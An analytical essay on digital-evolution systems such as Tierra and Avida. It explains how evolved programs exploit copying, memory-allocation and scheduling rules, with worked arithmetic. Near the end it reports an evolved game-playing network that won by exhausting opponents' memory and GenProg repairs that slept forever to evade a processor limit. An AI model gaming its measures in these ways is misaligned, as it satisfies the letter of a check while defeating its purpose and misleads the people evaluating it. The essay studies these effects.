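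With a genome of 51 instructions, the checks now come after every two copies, so one falls after 50 and the next after 52. The organism copies its last instruction, number 51, partway through a pair, then copies one more before the next check. Because Avida's memory is circular, that extra instruction is the first one in the genome, whether the read head returns to the beginning or continues into the unfinished copy. The check therefore looks at the wrong instruction, and the organism begins a second round of copying.

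| Copies made at the check | Last instruction copied, genome of 51 | Last instruction copied, genome of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50th | 50th, the end: copying stops |
| 52 | 1st, second round | – |
| 100 | 49th, second round | – |
| 102 | 51st, the end: copying stops | – |

In the second round, the end falls on copy number 102, which is even, so the check detects it. With 50 instructions, the end falls on an even number in the first round, so the same mutated loop stops where it should.

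In general, if the genome has $L$ instructions and the loop makes $k$ copies before each check, the end comes up at every multiple of $L$ and a check at every multiple of $k$. Unless something else intervenes, copying stops at the first number that is both:

$$\text{instructions copied} = \operatorname{lcm}(L, k)$$

For $k = 2$, this is $L$ when $L$ is even and $2L$ when it is odd. A loop with three copy instructions would triple a genome of 50 instructions but copy one of 51 correctly. 72etq has a similar problem with lengths that its loop does not divide evenly, but its counter runs past zero and does not return to it, whereas the Avida loop reaches the end again.

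A single mutation can satisfy both conditions. The ancestor has 50 instructions, so an insertion that puts a second copy instruction into its loop brings the genome to 51. A mutation that instead replaces another instruction in the loop with a copy instruction leaves the length at 50 and causes no doubling.

Misevic (2006), in *Digital Sex*, gives the experimental settings needed to estimate how often this should happen: one insertion for every 2,000 instructions copied, 26 kinds of instruction to insert, and populations of up to 3,600 organisms. The chance of inserting a copy instruction at one particular place is therefore about 1 in 52,000 per birth. A full population that still resembled the ancestor would produce such a mutant roughly once every 14 generations. The experiments ran for more than 10,000 generations, so the supply of mutants is very unlikely to have been the limiting factor.

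Selection may even have favoured the second copy instruction at first, since it unrolls the loop and reduces the number of checks. Doubling the genome would normally cancel that benefit by doubling the work. But Misevic had scaled each organism's basic processor time to its genome length so that short genomes would have no direct advantage, and this removed most of the penalty for long ones.

Doubled genomes took over in only some populations. Misevic compared 100 populations that reproduced asexually with 100 in which pairs of genomes exchanged a stretch of code before the offspring entered the population. At the end, the average genome was at least twice the ancestral length in 9 of the asexual populations and 35 of the sexual ones. He suggested that sex had made doublings more frequent, or had produced better combinations in the larger genomes, or both. Recombination could make doublings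 more frequent by bringing together a two-copy loop from one parent and an odd length from the other, whereas an asexual lineage has to acquire both through its own mutations.

The doublings mattered because the experiment was about how sex affects the organisation of genomes. Misevic dealt with them by repeating the analysis without the populations whose genomes had at least doubled, and by running another 200 populations in which an offspring's genome length could not differ from its parent's by more than 10 per cent. In both cases, the sexual populations no longer had the higher average fitness or longer genomes seen in the original data. In the new runs, the typical length was about 50 instructions in the sexual populations and 70 in the asexual ones.

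His main result held up better. The instructions for any one logic operation still lay closer together in the genome in sexual populations than in asexual ones. Instructions for different operations had also overlapped less in sexual populations, and they did so again in the new runs, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The second set of runs therefore showed that a detail of the copying loop had accounted for one of the apparent effects of sex, and possibly part of another, but not the rest.

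### Evolution with mutation switched off

A doubled Avida genome differs from its parent even if the machine makes no copying errors, because the organism's own program produces the difference. For a similar reason, Tierra's organisms kept evolving after Ray switched mutation off. Their offspring were unlike either parent, and Ray called this a "casual, primitive, disorganized" kind of sex.

According to *Mutation*, evolution could continue without random bit flips or errors in executing instructions, but only once the community was complex enough to contain parasites. This makes sense because a soup of identical ancestors that execute and copy perfectly has no source of differences. Ray attributed the continued evolution to the parasites' sloppy copying but left the exact mechanism open.

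Tierra's rules suggest at least two ways in which code from different organisms could get mixed. One can occur when an organism measures itself. If it has lost its end marker in an earlier rearrangement, its search for the end continues to the next matching template, which may belong to a neighbour or to the remains of a dead organism. The organism then copies everything up to that template. If the copy is within the size limit, the daughter starts with its mother's code and ends with another organism's.

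The other can begin when the reaper kills a host while a parasite is halfway through copying itself with the host's copy loop. The dead host's code stays in place, so the copying continues at first. But the memory is free, and the machine may assign it to another organism's offspring. The mother of that offspring then begins to write over the loop while the parasite's processor is still executing it. The processor may leave the loop early, with the addresses of the half-finished copy still in its registers, and run on into the new code. If that code supplies a different source address, the rest of the parasite's daughter will be copied from a different organism.

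This second route would explain why parasites in particular copy so badly. The ancestor runs its copy loop inside its own block, where no other organism can write while it is alive. A parasite's own block has the same protection, but the parasite uses the copy loop in its host's block, which loses its protection when the host dies.

Tierra's design allows every one of these steps, so none of them requires a coding error. But an experimenter who sets the mutation rate to zero in such a system would be wrong to attribute all remaining change to selection among existing types.

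### Organisms that need a relative beside them

In some Tierra runs, hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, and the survivors' neighbours were mostly close relatives. *Tierra Update* reports that organisms then evolved that could reproduce only in groups. Ray called them social. Two of them had 61 instructions each, and one of these could find the end of its own code only when a relative lay exactly beside it in memory.

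Tierra's templates make this kind of dependence possible. Nothing in the soup marks where one organism ends and the next begins, and the template search only looks for a pattern of do-nothing instructions. If one organism ends with two of these instructions and its neighbour begins with two more, together they form a template of four, which the search will find even though neither organism contains it. If the neighbour dies and something else takes its place, or if there is a gap of even one instruction, the pattern changes and the search fails or stops somewhere else.

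Organisms also cooperated through the instruction pointer. Lehman and colleagues describe organisms that executed partly their own code and partly that of an identical neighbour. Because the two programs are the same, the processor can run either without changing the result, provided the registers hold the right addresses.

Ray explained the cooperation by kinship: an organism that helps its sister reproduce passes on some of its own genes. That may be part of it, but the dependence could also have arisen without any benefit from helping. In a soup full of near-identical organisms, one that loses half of its end marker is no worse off as long as its neighbour supplies the missing half. Selection would not remove the mutation, and would favour it if the shorter program copies faster. One could test this by comparing how quickly the social organisms and their self-sufficient relatives reproduce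 in the same crowded soup.

A new class of parasite, which Ray called cheaters, exploited this arrangement. A cheater sat between two social organisms. When execution passed from one towards the other, it entered the cheater, whose code gave the processor the cheater's size and location. The processor then copied the cheater. Hyper-parasites had captured the parasites' processors in the same way. In both cases, the victim's program continued with whatever numbers it found in the processor, as any Tierran program does.

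### Replicators that no one wrote

Every organism discussed so far descends from a hand-written ancestor with a working copy loop. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024) started with random code instead. They repeatedly joined short programs in pairs, ran them so that each could overwrite the other, and separated them, with no fitness function. Programs that copied themselves eventually appeared and spread in several programming languages.

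One of the simulated worlds was an emulated Z80, a 1970s processor that wasn't designed with evolution in mind. The early replicators there used the stack. The Z80's push instruction saves a number for later by writing two bytes into memory and moving the stack pointer down by two. A program that keeps pushing therefore overwrites a stretch of memory, and if the bytes it writes are its own code, it has copied itself. Later replicators used the Z80's block-copy instructions, which copy a stretch of memory without needing a loop in the program. In this case, evolution went from exploiting a side effect of one instruction to using others for their intended purpose.

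## Memory allocation and the rules of birth

An organism that copies itself needs space for the copy, and in a crowded memory another program usually occupies that space or did until recently. The designer has to decide which organisms may write where, how much space an organism may request and when a partly filled block counts as an offspring. Mutants can do a lot of damage through these rules, sometimes without gaining anything. Most of the evidence comes from manuals and designers' descriptions, which report what mutants tend to do but seldom give data from runs.

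### A memory without owners

Core World had no rule about memory ownership. *Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) describes a simulator called VENUS, which is very probably Core World or its immediate forerunner, although Ofria and Wilke date Core World to 1990. Both systems take their instructions from Core War and have a copy instruction that sometimes writes something random.

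The memory of VENUS is a ring of 3,584 places, each holding one of ten kinds of instruction. Up to 220 instruction pointers can run through it at once, and any instruction can change whatever lies within a set distance. Many runs began with a self-copying program of eight instructions, which needed 18 updates of the memory to reproduce. It spread at first, but a single changed instruction or stray pointer in its code was enough to stop a copy from replicating. Programs written for Core War tournaments also died out.

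Some damaged copies still had a working copy loop, which now copied a single instruction repeatedly into the surrounding memory. In one run, 1,323 addition instructions had flooded the memory after about 32 million executed instructions. Only 78 pointers were still active, nearly all trapped at jumps that led back to themselves. In another run, one kind of conditional jump filled about three quarters of the memory. Rasmussen and colleagues found that the copy instruction had nearly disappeared in such cases, presumably because the loops had overwritten it.

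Ofria and Wilke describe the outcome as a collapse into a nonliving state, which simplifies what happened. Activity did stop in some runs, but one run produced two large structures made mostly of copy instructions and instructions that start a new pointer. The copy instructions spread both kinds of instruction, and the new pointers kept them running. This mixture was very hard to disrupt. However, it never made an exact copy of itself, and it merged with whatever it touched. "Everything that meets has sex!" the team wrote. The merging made it difficult to tell an organism from its environment.

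Write protection may not explain why Tierra succeeded where this system had failed. Rasmussen and colleagues attributed much of the failure to their brittle instructions, and Ray changed the language when he introduced ownership. A fairer test would be to run Tierra with write protection turned off, which its settings allow.

### Who may write where in Tierra

*Tierra.doc*, the simulator's manual (Ray, 1998), divides memory into three classes relative to the running organism: its own, other organisms' and free. For each class, a number from 0 to 7 determines whether the organism may read, write or execute there. The sample settings forbid only writing in other organisms' memory, so an organism can also write in free memory.

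A different number would also prevent organisms from executing code in each other's memory. The 45-instruction parasite could then find a host's copying code but not run it. Using this setting requires changing a line of the source code and recompiling, because the distributed version includes only write protection. Ray explains that each kind of protection takes processor time and that write protection is the only kind people are likely to use. Letting organisms execute each other's code, which parasites depend on, therefore also saves processor time. That saving was probably not the only reason for allowing it, since Ray also presents the arrangement as an imitation of a semi-permeable cell membrane.

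When the reaper kills an organism, the code left behind has no owner, so any organism may read it, run it or write over it. Ray clearly expected organisms to use such code, because Tierra can record whether each genotype executes instructions in free memory, copies instructions from it or matches templates in it.

A dead organism's code usually stays intact until something overwrites it. A sample screen in Ray's manual shows about 1,000 births per million executed instructions, with an average size of 76. At that rate, new organisms could overwrite a soup of 60,000 memory locations in less than a million instructions. Background mutation also affects free memory, but at its usual rate it would take about 7.5 million instructions to hit a particular stretch of 80 locations. As far as Ray's descriptions show, the machine does not clear the old code when it assigns the space to a new offspring.

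### How much an organism may request

A Tierran organism is supposed to request an amount of memory equal to its own length, but the machine does not check how the organism calculated the number. A damaged program might shift the number left too many times, and nine extra shifts turn 80 into 40,960. If there isn't enough free memory, the reaper kills organisms to make room.

Ray added a setting called MaxMalMult, which makes a memory request fail if it exceeds a chosen multiple of the mother's size. The sample value is 3, so an organism of 80 instructions can reserve at most 240 places. Without the limit, he explains, a mutant could request the whole soup and cause a massive kill-off. He doesn't say whether this ever happened or he only foresaw it.

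The limit depends on the mother's size, so it slows growth without capping it. If each generation reserved as much as it could, the blocks would grow from 80 places to 240, then 720, and reach 58,320 in the sixth generation, nearly the whole soup. Other rules make this unlikely, since a larger mother has to copy more before she can divide.

A mutant might not benefit from requesting the whole soup. Its rivals would die, but it would then have a huge block to fill, and the reaper might kill it too. The limit makes sense either way, because without it a single faulty subtraction could end an experiment.

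### Tiny cells and empty cells

The MinCellSize setting makes a division fail if the daughter would be too small. Ray writes that without a lower limit, some mutants tend to spawn large numbers of very small cells. His sample file sets the minimum at 12 instructions, but the explanation that follows it gives 8. Both values are below the length of the smallest self-copying organism he lists, which has 22 instructions.

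These mutants may not have been exploiting anything. In Tierra, an organism gains nothing from having many offspring unless they also reproduce, and an eight-instruction fragment could reproduce only by running a neighbour's code. Ray reports no numbers and does not say whether any of the tiny cells reproduced. More likely, copying errors kept producing such mutants, and each one took memory and processor time from its neighbours before it died. The minimum size would then protect against a recurring malfunction.

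A third setting, MovPropThrDiv, requires the mother to copy a certain number of instructions into the daughter's block before dividing. Ray says that without it, mutants would "spew out large numbers of empty cells". The copy loop accounts for about 800 of the 813 instructions the ancestor executes per offspring. A mutant that skipped it could release an empty cell roughly every 13 instructions, or about sixty in the time the ancestor takes to produce one offspring. If each cell occupied 80 places in memory, the mutant could fill the soup to the level at which the reaper starts work in ten such periods.

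With the sample value of 0.7, a mother of 80 instructions has to make at least 56 copies. At ten instructions per copy, this lengthens a fraudulent birth to about 570 instructions, so the mutant would produce only about 1.4 times as many offspring as the ancestor.

The machine counts copies but does not check where they go. Ray acknowledges that the mother could put all 56 in the same location, leaving the daughter with one new instruction and 79 old ones. The optional rule that organisms must breed true would be a stricter check, but Ray provides it as a way to stop evolution, and a rule that allows useful mutations will also allow some useless offspring.

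An "empty" cell may still contain code if the machine leaves the old code in place. Suppose the daughter's block exactly covers the remains of a dead organism. At division, the daughter gets a processor, which executes whatever is in the block, so if the remains are intact, the dead program runs again. The mother would gain nothing from reviving an unrelated organism, but in a soup full of near-identical organisms, the dead one would often be a close relative. A mother could then copy only the first 56 of her 80 instructions and still have a complete offspring, because the dead relative's code would supply the last 24. This would save 30 per cent of the copying whenever the old and new blocks lined up. The rules seem to allow it, but none of the notable organisms that Ray lists is an example.

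### Which organisms the copying rule would have stopped

Ray describes the copying requirement in two ways. A comment in his sample file defines it as the minimum proportion of the daughter that must be filled by copying, while the explanation defines it as a proportion of the mother's size. The two are equivalent when the daughter is the same size as the mother. But if an 80-instruction mother reserves 240 places for its daughter, it must copy 168 instructions under the first definition and only 56 under the second.

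The birth of Tierra's best-known organism, the 45-instruction parasite, also depends on whether the 70 per cent copying requirement is based on the mother's length or the daughter's. The first such parasite has a mother of 80 instructions, which copies only 45 of them. This is enough if the requirement is 70 per cent of the daughter's length, or 32 instructions. If it is 70 per cent of the mother's length, or 56 instructions, the machine should refuse the birth, at least at the first attempt.

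The organism 72etq, which unrolled its copy loop, would have failed to reproduce under both descriptions. With blocks of 72 places for both mother and offspring, it would need to make 51 copies, but its loop makes only 36. Since it did reproduce, the threshold in that run must have been no higher than one half, unless the rule worked differently or did not yet exist.

More generally, suppose that a lineage keeps the same block size $b$ from one generation to the next, and that each mother copies $g$ instructions. With a threshold of $\theta$, she can divide only if

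$$g \geq \theta b, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{b}{g} \leq \frac{1}{\theta}.$$

At a threshold of one half, the block can be at most twice as long as the code, and in 72etq it is exactly twice as long. At 0.7, it can be only 1.43 times as long. Raising the threshold to stop empty cells would therefore also have stopped 72etq from doubling its block, unless it made 15 more copies per offspring.

### Where the offspring goes

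Until version 4.0, Tierra placed offspring by first fit, which searched from the left end of memory and used the first free block that was large enough. Chris Stephenson of IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center then contributed a new allocator, which arranges the free blocks in a tree. Ray lists seven ways of using it, including first fit. Another, better fit, moves down the tree towards a block closer in size to the request, although it doesn't always find the best one. Two others choose a random position or one near the mother, and the remaining three use an address that the organism supplies.

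Suppose the soup has a free block of 300 places near its left end and another, 20,000 addresses further on, of 82 places. First fit puts an 80-instruction daughter in the large block and leaves 220 places free. Better fit may put it in the small block, leaving a gap of two places that nothing can use. The daughter would have different neighbours in each case.

A parasite needs a host within the search limit, which in the sample settings is five times the average organism's length, or 400 places at an average of 80 instructions. The same settings count anything within 20 average lengths, or 1,600 places, as near, so a daughter placed near her mother could still land well outside the range of the host her mother had used. Keeping daughters near their mothers would therefore not necessarily harm parasites by collecting them in groups without a host.

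Social organisms depend even more on their positions. One of the two 61-instruction forms needed a relative directly next to it. According to Ray, the other uses a template in its tail to jump back to its head, and a relative catches the jump even if there is some space between them. The second form prevailed, which did not surprise Ray because its mechanism is less fragile.

Allocation may help explain how the fragile form could exist. When nearly every organism has 61 instructions, a death tends to leave a hole of exactly 61 places, and the next daughter fills it without a gap. Organisms of other sizes disturb this pattern. The cheater that Ray names as the main invader of these communities has 27 instructions, so two cheaters fit into the hole left by one social organism, with seven places to spare. That would put them between two social organisms, where they need to be. Ray doesn't discuss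 this arithmetic, and confirming the explanation would require a record of where births and deaths occurred.

Letting organisms choose the address where a daughter is placed creates another opportunity for exploitation, because the machine may first have to free memory near that address. When the reaper worked through its queue in order, it could kill many organisms elsewhere before it reached one in the right area, and Ray says this made it difficult for populations to grow. He added an option that restricts the killing to the area of the request. With that option on, an organism whose register happened to hold a rival's address could get the reaper to clear space around the rival. Selection might favour this, especially if the organism's relatives lived somewhere else.

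Ray describes these modes but gives no results from runs comparing them, and their effects on evolution seem largely unexplored. Comparing them would be fairly easy, because a Tierra run with the same random seed and settings repeats exactly. Each mode would still need many seeds, since moving a single daughter changes the rest of the run.

### Avida's rules

An Avida organism cannot cause a kill-off by requesting too much memory, because its memory is private and it does not choose the amount. According to Ofria and Wilke, the allocate instruction always adds as much space as the largest permitted offspring would need.

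The conditions for a birth otherwise resemble Tierra's:

| | Tierra, sample settings | Avida |
|---|---|---|
| Space for the offspring | Up to 3 times the mother's size, at the mother's request | Always the largest permitted offspring size |
| Minimum size | 12 instructions for the offspring | 10 instructions for parent and offspring |
| Minimum copying | 0.7 times the mother's size | Half of the offspring's memory |
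| Minimum execution | None | Half of the parent's program |

To produce an exact copy of itself in Avida, a 50-instruction ancestor must copy into at least 25 places in the offspring's memory and execute at least 25 instructions. Ofria and Wilke state the copying rule in terms of how much of the offspring's memory the parent has copied into. If Avida enforces the rule this way, a parent could not satisfy it by writing repeatedly to the same place, although that would work in Tierra.

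They do not say which behaviours led to these conditions. The execution requirement would stop a short loop from reproducing while carrying a long stretch of unused code. A newly doubled genome would also be close to the limit if only its first half ran.

The experimenter also decides what new memory contains before the organism writes to it. It can hold copies of a default instruction, typically the do-nothing instruction nop-A, or random code. The choice doesn't affect an organism that copies its whole genome in order, but if the write head jumps ahead, the initial contents of the places it skips become part of the offspring.

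A genome of 50 instructions might include 20 copies of nop-A in a row. If new memory is full of nop-A, an organism that moved its heads past this stretch would produce a perfect offspring after copying only the other 30 instructions. The rules would permit this because the organism would have copied more than half of its genome. If new memory held random code, the same jump would put 20 random instructions into each offspring. The lineage would almost never breed true, and the mutation rates set by the experimenter would not account for this variation. If new memory held a dead organism's code, as it appears to in Tierra, the jump would combine two genomes. Experiments comparing these initial contents would show whether organisms ever evolve to use them, but Ofria and Wilke report none.

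Experiments have tested a related setting that determines which organism dies to make room for a newborn. When the choice is random, about half of the organisms in Avida die before producing any offspring. Ofria and Wilke cite experiments in which evolution was faster when the oldest neighbour died first, a rule that gave all organisms roughly the same chance to reproduce. On a two-dimensional grid, this rule kills the parent in 40 per cent of births.

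By default, an organism in Avida dies only when a newborn replaces it, so if every organism loses the ability to reproduce, none die and the world stays full of sterile programs. Ofria and Wilke warn that this can produce confusing results if the researcher does not notice the cause. Avida can also kill organisms after they execute a certain number of instructions, which would empty such a world. Tierra stops the run after a set period without births, which is five million instructions in Ray's sample file.

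### Winning by exhausting an opponent's memory

A program is vulnerable if others can determine how much memory it reserves, even if nothing in its world reproduces. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate course on artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row ticktacktoe on an infinite board. Most entries searched through possible moves. One was an evolved neural network that gave its moves as coordinates, which could be extremely large.

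An evolved program won many games by choosing a very distant square on its first move. Opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. If a program stored every square of the grid, a move 100,000 squares away both horizontally and vertically would require at least 10 billion squares. At one byte each, that is ten gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer had in 1997.

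This anecdote is first-hand but has no figures for how many games the network won this way. The network was not a digital organism, since it did not copy itself and its success depended on game results. But its opponents, like Tierra without MaxMalMult, tried to reserve however much memory a number from another program implied.

The far-away move was arguably legal, because an infinite board has squares at every distance. The coding error was in the opponents, which could not represent the board that the rules described. Storing a list of the occupied squares would have avoided the error, because such a list takes about the same amount of memory wherever the moves are.

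## How processor time is shared out

A digital organism can outbreed its rivals by copying itself in fewer steps or by running more often. The scheduler is the part of the virtual machine that decides which organism runs and for how long, and its settings can determine whether organisms shrink to a few dozen instructions or grow to thousands. According to the settings page of MacTierra, a Macintosh version of Tierra, selection on size is "very important in directing the dynamics of Tierra runs". Almost all the evidence for Tierra comes from Ray, who often describes only one run or a few.

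### Length and the time slice

A longer organism has more to copy. If it executes $c$ instructions for each one it copies, an organism of length $L$ needs about $cL$ instructions per offspring. Suppose the scheduler gives it a time slice of $kL^p$ instructions, with the same $k$ and $p$ for everyone. In one round, in which every organism gets one turn, it produces on average

$$\frac{kL^p}{cL} = \frac{k}{c}\,L^{\,p-1} \text{ offspring.}$$

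Each organism's time slice is proportional to its length raised to the power $p$. With $p = 0$, every organism gets the same slice, so one of 40 instructions breeds twice as fast as one of 80. With $p = 1$, the longer organism's extra time exactly covers its extra copying, and both breed at the same rate. With $p = 1.2$, the longer one has $2^{0.2}$ times as many offspring, or about 15 per cent more.

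In Tierra, the setting SizDepSlice determines whether a slice depends on the organism's size, and SlicePow sets the exponent $p$. In Ray's sample file, SizDepSlice is zero, and the machine draws each slice at random from 0 to 50 instructions, with an average of 25. The ancestor needs 813 instructions per offspring, or about 33 turns. The 45-instruction parasite runs the same copy loop but needs only about 463 instructions, or 19 turns, so it breeds about 1.75 times as fast as its host while hosts are within reach. If slices were proportional to length, the parasite would get little more than half of its host's time and lose this advantage. This helps explain why small parasites flourished when the settings favoured small organisms.

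Small differences in length mattered less than the formula suggests. Ray ran pairs of sizes against each other, with mutation switched off and settings that favoured small organisms. Organisms of 79 instructions settled into a stable cycle with rivals of 80 or 81. Against rivals of 82, the cycle broke down after about 4 million executed instructions, but neither size became dominant. The shorter organism had a clear advantage only when its rival was 90 instructions long, and it needed about 6 million executed instructions to drive a rival of 93 to extinction. With equal slices, the formula would give the 79-instruction organism an advantage of 4 per cent over one of 82 and 18 per cent over one of 93.

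One possible reason is that offspring come in whole numbers. If most organisms live just long enough to reproduce once, finishing slightly early gains nothing unless it leaves time for a second offspring. Processor time also comes in whole turns. With fixed slices of 25 instructions, a program built like the ancestor would need 34 turns to produce its first offspring if it were 79, 80 or 81 instructions long, and 35 turns if it were 82. The stable cycle also broke down at 82, though this may be a coincidence. Larger differences in speed did matter. An 89-instruction organism that executed about 40 per cent more instructions than normal died out in less than a million instructions.

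### When length costs nothing

When $p = 1$, length drops out of the formula, leaving only $c$, so selection favours programs that execute fewer instructions per instruction copied. In *efficient code*, Ray measures this by dividing the number of instructions executed during replication by the organism's length. The ancestor executes 10.5 instructions for each one it copies when producing its first offspring, and loop unrolling reduced this figure in evolved programs.

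However, Tierra bases the slice on the size of an organism's block of memory, which need not equal the length of its code. If the block has $b$ places and the organism copies only $g$ instructions, the formula becomes

$$\text{offspring per round} \propto \frac{b^p}{c\,g}.$$

An organism can therefore gain by increasing $b$ without increasing $g$. The 36-instruction program 72etq did this by reserving 72 places when slices were proportional to block size. Ignoring fixed overhead, the ancestor scores $80/(10 \times 80) = 0.10$ and 72etq scores $72/(6 \times 36) = 0.33$. The more efficient loop accounts for a factor of 1.67 in this difference, and the unfilled half of the block accounts for a factor of 2.

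Ray's longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion instructions, used size-neutral slices. In these runs, genome length jumped from the 80s to the hundreds as late as 1.44 billion instructions. Ray had raised the search limit for templates to 10,000 places so that large organisms could evolve if their size gave them some algorithmic advantage. The scheduler itself gave them very little advantage, because spreading the ancestor's fixed overhead of 13 instructions over a genome of 400 instead of 80 improves the rate of reproduction by only about 1 per cent. Ray defined an organism's size as the size of its block, so empty space like that in 72etq could account for part of the increase, but he doesn't indicate that it did.

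Growth eventually became dangerous because Ray had set the mutation rate per instruction copied. At his usual rates, a genome of 1,000 instructions would pick up an average of 0.4 to 1 error each time it was copied, more than ten times as many as the ancestor's genome. Two communities died out shortly after their dominant genome size moved from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray thought their genomes might have "melted". His later manual describes setting mutation rates per generation instead. With the settings in the sample file, about one organism in eight gets a copying error, and the machine adjusts the underlying rate as the average genome size changes.

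When the settings favoured large organisms, genomes usually grew by small steps and levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions, although one run passed 23,000. Ray notes that the growth did not come from joining organisms end to end, but genomes could still have been padded in subtler ways.

Tierra also has a scheduler modelled on photosynthesis. Imaginary photons fall on the soup at random, and when one hits an organism, the organism gets a slice of processor time based on how well its code at that spot matches an arbitrary word. The sample word is "chlorophill", spelled without a y because Tierra's 32 symbols are the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to v. The slice, in instructions, is the number of matches raised to the power 1.5, so a full match of 11 gives 36 instructions and a match of two gives about three. Selection should favour organisms that carry the word in their code,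 even if it contributes nothing to copying. This would not be an exploit, because Ray's rule explicitly rewards the match.

### What the reaper's queue selects for

An organism benefits from extra processor time only if it lives long enough to use it. In Tierra, its lifespan depends partly on its errors, because errors move it up the reaper's queue.

In a sample run in Ray's manual, the soup holds 376 organisms, and one dies for every 1,135 instructions executed (881 per million). Each organism executes about three instructions between deaths. If the reaper always kills the organism at the top of the queue, each death moves the others up one place, so an organism reaches the top after executing about 1,130 instructions. That gives the ancestor enough time to produce its first offspring, which takes 839 instructions, but not its second, which would be ready after 1,652. An error moves an organism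 up one extra place, which shortens its life by about three instructions.

A single error therefore hardly matters. In the manual's listing of one size class, the most common genotype had 61 adults and made two errors, while two genotypes that made only one error had four and six adults. Repeated errors are more serious. Parasites fail repeatedly when hosts are scarce, even though their code is no worse than when hosts were plentiful, so the queue penalises dependence on scarce neighbours as well as defective code.

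The reaper does not directly penalise sterility. A program that loops through do-nothing instructions makes no errors, so it can live about as long as one that reproduces, occupying memory until the reaper reaches it.

Later versions of Tierra can make death partly random. In the sample file, the reaper chooses from the top 30 per cent of the queue, or about 113 organisms in a population of 376. By the same arithmetic, an error-free organism enters this group after executing about 790 instructions, shortly before the ancestor would finish its first offspring. From then on, its chance of dying is roughly 1 in 113 for every three instructions it executes. Finishing 30 instructions earlier would avoid ten such risks, so small improvements in speed should matter more under this rule than when the reaper always kills the organism at the top.

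### Merit and genome length in Avida

In Avida, an organism's merit sets its share of processor time. If every organism started with the same merit, short genomes would have an advantage, as they do in Tierra when time slices are equal. Selection would then tend to remove spare code in which logic operations might evolve. Avida therefore lets the experimenter base merit on genome length and add rewards for logic operations.

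The experimenter can measure length by counting all the instructions in the genome, only those that the parent copied into it, or only those that the organism executed. A fourth option is to use the lesser of the copied and executed lengths. Avida 2.12.4 stores each organism's genome length, copied size and executed size alongside its merit, according to a copy of its source code hosted by the operating-system project DragonFly BSD.

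The choice matters because useless code can pay for itself. Suppose an organism spends $d$ instructions on things other than copying, such as logic operations. If merit equals length, its rate of reproduction is proportional to

$$\frac{L}{d + cL}.$$

This rate increases with $L$, because a longer genome brings more processor time while $d$ stays the same. For example, an organism of 50 instructions that executes four instructions for each one it copies, and 200 for other work, has a rate of $50/400 = 0.125$. If it adds 50 useless instructions that it copies but never runs, the rate rises by a third, to $100/600 = 0.167$.

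An organism can also run padding that it did not have to copy, if new memory already contains do-nothing instructions and the organism moves its write head past them. The table shows how 50 instructions of padding would change the example organism's rate of reproduction, assuming that it runs the padding either once or not at all and that moving the head takes no processor time.

| Merit based on | Padding copied, never run | Padding run, never copied | Padding copied and run |
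|---|---|---|---|
| Full length | +33% | +78% | +23% |
| Copied length | +33% | −11% | +23% |
| Executed length | −33% | +78% | +23% |
| Lesser of copied and executed length | −33% | −11% | +23% |

Using the shorter length removes the advantage of the first two kinds of padding. The third kind still benefits the organism because it fully satisfies the rule. If there were no fixed overhead ($d = 0$), this third kind would be a slight disadvantage.

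It is harder to show that Avida organisms actually padded their genomes. The lesser-length option suggests that the designers had either seen padding or expected it. The closest thing to a test is Misevic's experiments, in which basic processor time rose with genome length and doubled genomes took over some populations. But the doublings came from a quirk of the copy loop, so the experiments show that long genomes can spread when the scheduler gives them more processor time, not that they spread because of it.

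The clearest case of padding for processor time is 72etq, in Tierra. It copied only 36 instructions but reserved 72 places, and Tierra based time slices on the reserved length. If Tierra had used the copied length instead, 72etq would have gained no extra time from the padding.

### Taking turns and running in parallel

Tierra's organisms take turns, and each executes its whole slice before the next one moves. Ray wrote that this approximates parallel execution as long as the slice is short compared with the time an organism needs to reproduce. Slices of 25 instructions meet this condition easily. Slices that grow with length may not, since the number of turns per offspring is

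$$\frac{cL}{L^p} = c\,L^{\,1-p}.$$

If an organism must execute ten instructions for each one it copies, then at $p = 1$ it needs ten turns to copy itself, whatever its length. At $p = 1.2$, an organism of 80 instructions needs about four turns, and one of 23,000 needs only 1.3. The longer organism could copy most of its genome before any neighbour executed an instruction. A setting meant to favour length would also protect large organisms from interference while they copied.

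Avida comes much closer to parallel execution. Ofria and Wilke explain that if all organisms have equal merit, each executes one instruction before any executes a second. Avida divides time into updates, each lasting until organisms have executed an average of 30 instructions. When merits differ, one scheduler divides the instructions as nearly as possible in proportion to merit. Another picks the next organism at random, with probability proportional to merit, so the shares match merit on average but vary in the short run.

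The exact scheduler used to be the default because it was faster, but it occasionally caused what Ofria and Wilke call "odd effects". Organisms could become synchronised, especially when mutation rates were low and one genotype made up much of the population. They do not describe the effects, but suppose two identical neighbours are due to divide in the same round. The one that comes first in the scheduler's order may put its offspring in the other's cell, killing its neighbour one instruction before it would have reproduced. A researcher might then mistake an outcome decided by scheduling order for a difference in fitness.

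Random scheduling breaks up this pattern by letting identical organisms drift out of step. When the average organism has executed 400 instructions, organisms entitled to equal processor time will typically have executed about 20 more or fewer. In a later edition of the guide, Ofria, Wilke and David Bryson report that the random scheduler is now the default and about as fast as the exact one.

According to the later edition, Avida now by default kills an organism after it has executed a number of instructions proportional to its genome length. This prevents sterile populations from surviving indefinitely, but also gives organisms with longer genomes longer lives. If copying time increases in the same proportion, the advantage mostly cancels out, as it does with size-neutral slices in Tierra. But an organism that added length without having to copy it would gain time to reproduce.

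### Work that does not count

A scheduler can limit only the processor use that it counts. In Tierra, a do-nothing instruction uses as much of the time slice as a copy instruction, so an organism that idles has less time to copy itself. A template search seems to count as a single instruction however far it goes. The ancestor's copy loop searches for a template on every pass, and its total of 813 instructions per offspring leaves no room for counting each search as more than one. The real computer has to examine each place in memory along the way, but a parasite uses no more virtual time to find a host 300 places away than one next door. Depending on distant neighbours therefore takes less virtual time than it would if the machine counted every place searched.

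Avida also measures its age limit in executed instructions, so an organism that runs slowly ages slowly. One with almost no merit could survive for a very long time if no newborn replaced it, but it would gain little because it would reproduce just as slowly.

A similar way of counting caused trouble in GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. GenProg's candidates are not digital organisms, since the system copies them and scores them by the number of tests they pass. Lehman and colleagues retell a case from earlier work in which the experimenters also limited each candidate's processor use to stop runaway computations, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

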